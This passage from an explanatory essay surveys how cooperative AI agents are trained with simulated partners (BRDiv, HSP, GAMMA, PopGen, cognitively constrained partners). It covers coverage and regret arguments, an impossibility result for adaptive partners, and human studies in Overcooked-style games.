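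The metric helps a little. If a developer picks a convention at random for each place and doesn't check for duplicates, coverage averages 0.44. Requiring a score of 6 raises the average to 0.50. If the developer knows only that A is the most common convention, gives it one place, and fills the other at random from the remaining three, the average is 0.80.

The example gives every convention the same reward because unequal rewards can carry some information about partners. If A had a reward of 1 and the others 0.5, BRDiv would favour pairs that include A. That would help if partners choose the convention with the highest reward, but hurt if most of them follow a habit from elsewhere.

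### Covering everything instead

A defender of diversity metrics can reply that the developer should have made room for four partners. A population that requires every response in a minimum coverage set has a coverage of 1 whatever the frequencies are. Minimising the worst-case regret gives a similar guarantee, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it:

Σ_p f(p) · Regret(π, p) ≤ max_p Regret(π, p).

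An agent that misses at most 0.05 with every possible partner also misses at most 0.05 on average, however often it meets each one. A developer who can build such an agent therefore doesn't need to know those frequencies.

If there is room for only two partners, however, neither approach helps the developer choose which two. An agent that has learned two of the four responses has a regret of 1 with anyone who follows one of the other two conventions, so all six possible pairs have the same worst case. The shortage of room for partners is worse in larger games. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* that giving every strategy its own training partner soon becomes computationally difficult as tasks grow more complex.

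Frequencies can matter even after complete training, because the agent has to find out which partner it has. Suppose the agent knows all four responses but learns only whether each round succeeded. If it tries the conventions from most to least common, it fails in 0.36 rounds on average before it finds the right one. It fails in 2.64 rounds if it uses the reverse order, and in 1.5 if the order is random. Over ten rounds, the agent succeeds in an average of 9.64 with the best order and 7.36 with the worst. Over a thousand rounds, the difference would hardly matter.

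TALENTS, the agent that infers its partner's strategy during play, starts with equal weight on every cluster of strategies, in effect assuming they are equally common. It also keeps a minimum weight on each cluster in case the partner changes. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the partner halfway through a game. A version without the minimum weight kept acting on the first partner's strategy, and its reward fell noticeably in the second half.

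Li and colleagues also say that the weighting method limits the loss when a partner uses an entirely new strategy, since the agent does no worse than the best response to the closest strategy in training. How useful this limit is depends on how close that strategy is. In the game with four conventions, the best response to one convention earns nothing with a partner who follows another.

### Partners who are learning too

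The partners discussed so far each follow a fixed convention. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, ask whether an agent can learn to cooperate with a partner who also adapts. The agent, Alice, knows the payoffs but not the strategy of her partner, Bob, and the two play the same one-move game forever.

They compare Alice with a set E of simple strategies that she could have followed from the start, such as always choosing the same action. If V(π, φ) is her long-run average payoff when she follows π and Bob follows φ, her adaptive regret is

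R(π, φ) = max_{e in E} V(e, φ) − V(π, φ).

The comparison accounts for how Bob would have responded if Alice had behaved differently. Some regret is unavoidable if Bob is unforgiving. In one example, the players earn 2 if both choose their first option or both choose their second, and Bob also has a safe option that earns 1 whatever Alice does. One possible Bob plays his first option until Alice chooses her second, then plays safe forever. Another does the same with the options swapped. Alice can't tell them apart before she moves, so her best plan is to toss a coin and stick with the result, which averages 1.5 with either Bob.

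To exclude such partners, Loftin and Oliehoek require Bob to be open-ended. This means that each strategy e in E has a value μ_e, and if Alice commits to e from now on, her long-run average will be μ_e whatever happened before. Bob therefore always forgives early mistakes, although he may take a long time.

Their theorem shows that forgiveness is not enough. For any N of at least 3, there is a game with N actions for each player and a finite set E such that, whatever learning algorithm Alice uses, some open-ended Bob gives her an adaptive regret of at least

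½ · [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]²,

where δ can be any positive number below (N − 2)/N. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the game in the proof is a coordination game in which matching actions earn 1 and others earn 0. With N = 4 it is the game with four conventions, played for ever, and the bound comes as close as one likes to 0.125. For very large N it approaches 0.5.

The proof builds a different Bob for each kind of learner:

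- If Alice eventually settles on one action, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on he rewards only one action, which he has picked because she is unlikely to have settled on it.
- If Alice never stops exploring, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with each action and plays at random for longer than that. He would match any action if she kept to it, but she nearly always leaves too soon to find out.
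- If Alice might do either, Loftin and Oliehoek use whichever Bob causes her more regret.

The theorem doesn't show that agents will do badly with the adaptive partners they are likely to meet, because its game never ends and Bob's strategy depends on complete knowledge of Alice's algorithm. When Alice might do either, Bob's strategy may also be one that no computer program could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with every computable, open-ended partner.

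It does rule out a guarantee that holds for every adaptive partner of this kind. Bob's slowness can also arise from fictitious play, a standard learning rule that chooses the best response to the average of the other player's past actions. Suppose Bob follows this rule in the game with two good options. If Alice has played her first option for 1,000 rounds, she must play her second for more than 1,000 rounds before he changes. An agent that tests each option for 100 rounds would wrongly conclude that he never will.

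Loftin and Oliehoek suggest restricting Bob to adaptation that makes sense given his beliefs about Alice. He might adapt only if he expects to gain enough to justify a more complicated strategy, or he might reason only a few steps ahead about what she will do. Both are assumptions about partners, and they are hard to state precisely when both sides learn, because if Alice models Bob's beliefs about her, those beliefs depend on her strategy, which depends on her model of Bob.

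### Assumptions that are already there

Methods that use no human data also make assumptions about partners, though often implicitly. One is that partners are competent. BRDiv favours skilled partners, and Rahman and colleagues justify this by arguing that a reward-maximising agent would have no reason to use a policy with low returns. This assumption excludes people who are still learning or who want something other than the highest score.

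The set of possible test partners has a limit as well. Rahman and colleagues follow Stone and colleagues in considering only feasible partners, meaning those with whom some agent could do well enough. A partner p is feasible if

max_π J(π, p) ≥ θ,

where an expert chooses the threshold θ. Lowering θ admits more partners.

The condition depends on what a partner could achieve with the best possible teammate, so it doesn't always exclude weak players. The script that only puts tomatoes into pots never serves a soup, but an agent earned about 278 with it, so it passes any threshold up to that figure. A partner who stands still can also pass in a kitchen where one cook can do everything, but fails in a kitchen that needs two. So even a seemingly modest threshold affects which kinds of inactivity an agent has to handle.

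Methods that alter rewards, such as ZSC-Eval, are also limited by the developer's choice of which events count and how many points each can be worth. They will not produce a partner who cares mainly about keeping a corridor clear unless the developer has listed an event for it.

Sampling every training partner equally often is also an assumption about frequencies, and the frequencies depend on how the method divides up behaviour. If a method produces three partners who follow A by different routes and one partner each for B, C and D, the agent practises A half the time. If it produces one partner for each convention, the agent practises A a quarter of the time, which is still an assumption about how common A is.

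### Random preferences

Since assumptions are unavoidable, a developer can try to base them on what is known about real partners. Yu and colleagues observe that people often don't simply maximise a game's score. Their method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), therefore gives each partner a private reward that randomly weights game events, much as in ZSC-Eval, with a limit on how strong any preference can be. The partner trains alongside a teammate who maximises the game's own reward. HSP then counts the events in their games and selects partners by repeatedly adding the one whose counts differ most from those already chosen. These partners fill half of the training population, and partners from MEP, the population-entropy method, fill the other half.

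Yu and colleagues prove that, for any partner who doesn't adapt, some private reward makes that partner's behaviour an equilibrium of the two-player game. They also prove that some distribution of private rewards would train an agent almost as well as the true distribution of human policies. But the proof allows any reward function and doesn't identify the right distribution, so the random weights remain a guess. They suggest learning the distribution from human data in future work.

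Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, played with the agents. They first played freely and ranked the agents, clearly preferring HSP's, and then tried to score as highly as possible. In Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots, teams with the HSP agent averaged 382.5 points, while teams with agents from MEP, TrajeDi and Fictitious Co-Play averaged 317 to 324. The agents from those three methods mostly ignored the middle pot. In Distant Tomato, the HSP agent correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times a game, and the others never did. HSP also scored significantly higher in Counter Circuit, but all four methods had similar results in the two simpler onion kitchens.

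HSP's advantage was much smaller when its partners were models trained to imitate people. It did about as well as MEP in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Yu and colleagues found that these models covered only a narrow part of what people do, which would hide the benefit of preparing for unusual preferences.

Yu and colleagues' other comparisons suggest that the mixture of partners matters. Without MEP's partners, the agent did worse in Counter Circuit. When they skipped the selection step and kept all the partners with random preferences, the population grew from 36 to 54, but the agent did worse in two of the three kitchens tested. They blame duplicate partners, but the share of MEP partners also fell from a half to a third, which may have contributed.

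HSP can miss people who adapt, since its proof covers only partners who don't adapt. It can also miss preferences that a weighted list of events can't express, such as wanting to swap jobs after every soup. And because it selects partners by event counts, some of the variety it keeps may be superficial.

### Partners generated from recorded games

GAMMA, from Liang and colleagues, bases its assumptions about partners on recorded play. It trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs it. The encoder turns a recorded game into a vector z, which may reflect the player's strategy, skill or style. The decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. For each training game, GAMMA draws a new z from a standard normal distribution to produce a new partner for the agent.

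The recordings can come from people or from a generated population. Liang and colleagues also describe a human-adaptive version, GAMMA-HA, for developers who have a few human games. It first trains the autoencoder on games between simulated partners, then adjusts it using the human games. It encodes those games, averages their vectors to get z̄, and samples new partners around that point:

z ~ N(z̄, I).

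The agent therefore spends more of its practice with partners who resemble the recorded people. Liang and colleagues assumed that a developer would have only 20 to 50 human games.

Eighty people recruited online played with nine agents in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, a new version of it with both onions and tomatoes. In the new kitchen, an agent trained directly with MEP's partners averaged 64 points, and one trained with partners that GAMMA generated from the same population averaged 88. GAMMA-HA did best in both kitchens, scoring 60% higher than the best earlier method in Counter Circuit and 43% higher in Multi-strategy Counter.

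Human data was useful even without GAMMA. In Multi-strategy Counter, the best earlier method trained an agent with a simple model that imitated recorded people. That agent did better than all those trained directly with simulated populations. Strouse and colleagues found the opposite in the standard kitchens. Knowing what people do may be more valuable when a kitchen allows more strategies, but two studies with different agents aren't enough to establish this.

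Generating partners from the human games alone improved on the simple imitation in only one of the two kitchens. Liang and colleagues explain that a model trained on so few games easily ends up in situations it has not seen. By combining simulated and human games, GAMMA-HA avoided this problem. GAMMA-HA both recentres the samples and adjusts the networks on human data, so the tests with people don't separate the effects of these two changes.

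Gaps in a generative model's data can also carry over to the partners it generates. CoMeDi's population in Multi-strategy Counter contained no partner who used tomatoes. Liang and colleagues say this happened because CoMeDi's training discourages states from which the players can't recover, and mixing onion and tomato strategies can leave the kitchen in one. GAMMA's partners, generated from that population, used no tomatoes either. GAMMA's agent scored higher with people than CoMeDi's did, but both coped badly.

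The recentring step may overlook groups of people. Suppose half the recorded players lie at −2 on one dimension of z and half at +2. Their average is 0, and only about 5% of partners sampled around it would lie as far out as either group. GAMMA-HA would then train its agent mostly with intermediate players, who don't appear in the recordings. It may also miss people who differ from those recorded, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their online participants may not represent the wider population.

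### Partners described in words

A language model is trained on a lot of text about how people behave, so it might generate plausible partners without recorded games. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to write descriptions of partners, such as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot, and then to turn each description into a program.

PopGen first asks the model for many more descriptions than it needs, then asks it to select the best. Teiletche and colleagues measure the variety of K descriptions by converting each into a vector e_k of length 1 and taking the average distance between pairs:

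D = (2 / (K(K−1))) Σ_{k<l} √(2(1 − e_k · e_l)).

A language model rates the quality of each description, giving up to 5 points each for realism, relevance to the game and specificity. The realism score is the method's filter for human-like behaviour, but it is a language model's rating and is not based on observations of people.

Next, a language model writes code for each partner. A model that can interpret images checks the resulting games for whether the partner behaves as described, and another model suggests corrections. On average, 66% of the games matched their descriptions. When Teiletche and colleagues instead had the model write reward functions and trained partners on them, only 43% matched. So even when the model writes the partners' code directly, the population can differ a good deal from the list of behaviours that passed the realism check.

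They trained agents with PopGen's partners, giving each agent more practice with the partners it handled badly, and tested them in four games. The test partners were hand-written programs with distinct strategies, which the researchers had specified without language models. PopGen's agents had the highest average reward in every game, though their lead over CoMeDi in Point Mass Rendezvous and Overcooked was within the margin of error. The next table shows each agent's reward with its worst test partner, averaged over five training runs.

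| Game | PopGen | CoMeDi | MEP | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Mass Rendezvous | 1.41 | 1.40 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Predator-Prey | 1.33 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| Overcooked | 31.2 | 11.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The Overcooked result varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6, so some PopGen agents still failed with at least one partner. But the comparison reveals a weakness in Fictitious Co-Play's population. Most of its partners mainly fetched onions, so the Fictitious Co-Play agent had almost never needed to fetch any, and it put none in the pot when it played with the test partners.

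Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of different behaviours in Overcooked from one to eight, adding copies to keep the population at eight partners. With one or two behaviours, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst result improved sharply, averaging up to 39. The diversity score levelled off after four. This is better evidence for a link between diversity and performance than a comparison between methods, because the same procedure produced every population. But each added behaviour also made the population more likely to include a partner like the test partners, so the improvement may reflect coverage rather than diversity itself.

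Differences in wording can also be superficial. Descriptions of a cook who uses the left counter and one who uses the right may be far apart as text, even if an agent can serve both from the middle. PopGen may miss habits that people seldom put into words, such as hesitating at a doorway, and behaviour that a language model wrongly considers unrealistic. It also doesn't estimate how common each behaviour is. Teiletche and colleagues tested their agents only with programs and say a study with people is still necessary.

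### Partners with human reflexes

People and programs differ in speed and perception as well as in their goals. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) gives simulated partners some human limits and leaves the game's reward almost unchanged. The game is a version of Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land gently between two flags. The agent controls the main engine and the partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone.

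The limits come from published measurements of people. Each partner perceives the game with a typical delay of 80–110 milliseconds, takes another 60–80 to carry out an action, and then needs 120–150 before it can start a new one. It holds each control for at least 80 milliseconds. It notices changes in tilt or speed only above a threshold, roughly 4.5–8% for angles and 7–11% for speeds. Simmons and colleagues draw different limits for each of 45 partners, train the partners alone, and then train the agent with them.

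To check whether these partners play like people, they recorded 20 people from their department and its wider circle playing alone. They described each player by 22 features, such as how long the player presses each control, and compared groups by energy distance:

E(X, Y) = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|.

Here X and X′ are random players from one group, and Y and Y′ are random players from the other. The formula takes the average difference between the groups and subtracts the variety within each. The constrained partners were 4.12 from the people, compared with 7.41 for ordinary trained agents. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. The constraints made the partners more human-like, but they were still easy to tell from people.

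The remaining differences between people and constrained partners suggest which partners the method misses. People held the main engine on for 562 milliseconds on average, compared with 353 for constrained partners, and this duration varied more than three times as much among people. People left both controls alone 45% of the time, compared with 31% for constrained partners, and took about twice as long to correct a tilt. The limits slow a partner's reactions, but they don't make it wait to see what happens, as people tend to. The partners also all have the same goal, since they maximise the same reward, and none adapts to the agent over time.

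The agent trained with constrained partners showed no clear advantage when paired with other programs. It scored about the same as an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play on kinds of partner new to both, leading by 4.0 points (95% interval −1.8 to 10.0). It was also level with an agent from a population that trained together. It scored higher with unfamiliar kinds of partner (266.6) than with new constrained partners (203.4), while most other agents scored lower with unfamiliar kinds than with their own. But constrained partners were the hardest for all the agents, so this contrast partly reflects how difficult each agent's own kind of partner was.

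When Simmons and colleagues wrote the paper, they did not yet know whether the method helps agents play with people. They had ethical approval for a study in which 100 participants would play alone and with agents from four training methods. The study would also test whether those agents rank the same with people as they do with programs, so it would be valuable even if the constrained partners gave no advantage.

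### When the assumptions are wrong

A wrong assumption about partners can be worse than none. In the game with four conventions, suppose the developer has the frequencies backwards and believes that D accounts for 70% of encounters and C for 25%. Training with those two gives a coverage of 0.05, while choosing two different conventions at random gives 0.50 on average. Similarly, the onion-trained agent in Distant Tomato failed because its developers had in effect assumed that everyone would maximise the score and so would never cook tomatoes.

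More data doesn't always correct the mistake because, as Yu and colleagues warn, people trying to score highly may adapt to the agent's strategy. If an agent ruins every tomato soup, its partners may soon stop using tomatoes and will then appear in the records to prefer onions. To learn what people would otherwise do, a developer has to record them playing with other people or with agents that support several strategies.

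Another safeguard is to use the forecast for only part of the population. In the game with four conventions, the developer could give one place to the convention the forecast ranks first and fill the other at random from the remaining three. The table gives the average coverage.

| How the developer fills two places | Forecast correct | Forecast backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the forecast | 0.95 | 0.05 |
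| One from the forecast, one at random | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Both at random, without duplicates | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Compared with using the forecast for both places, the mixture's coverage is 0.15 lower if the forecast is correct and 0.29 higher if it is backwards. If these are the only two possibilities, the mixture has the highest expected coverage when the developer is between about 35% and 66% confident in the forecast. Above that range, using the forecast for both places has the highest expected coverage.

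The same idea works when there is room for every partner and the developer has to decide how often to practise with each. Let g(p) be the forecast frequency of partner p and u(p) a deliberately broad distribution that includes unusual partners. The agent trains with partner p at the frequency

q(p) = (1 − λ) · g(p) + λ · u(p),

where λ is the share of practice set aside for the broad distribution. Because regret is never negative, the average regret in use is at most the average regret in training multiplied by the largest value of f(p)/q(p).

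Suppose the forecast gives B only 1% of encounters when the true figure is 25%, gives A 94%, and is right about C and D. Without the broad distribution, the largest ratio is 25. Spreading 20% of practice equally over the four conventions raises B's share of practice to 5.8% and lowers the ratio to about 4.3. An average regret of 0.02 in training then guarantees at most 0.09 in use, compared with 0.50 under the forecast alone. If the forecast had left B out completely, there would be no guarantee without the broad distribution.

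The protection covers only partners in the broad distribution, so the developer still has to decide what counts as unusual. After using the forecast to fill most of the places, a developer can use the best-response diversity (BRDiv) score to find partners who need responses that the likely partners don't teach. Saboteurs should get few of those remaining places, since real partners seldom behave like them. A partner with whom failure would be dangerous may be worth including even if the agent is forecast to almost never meet one.
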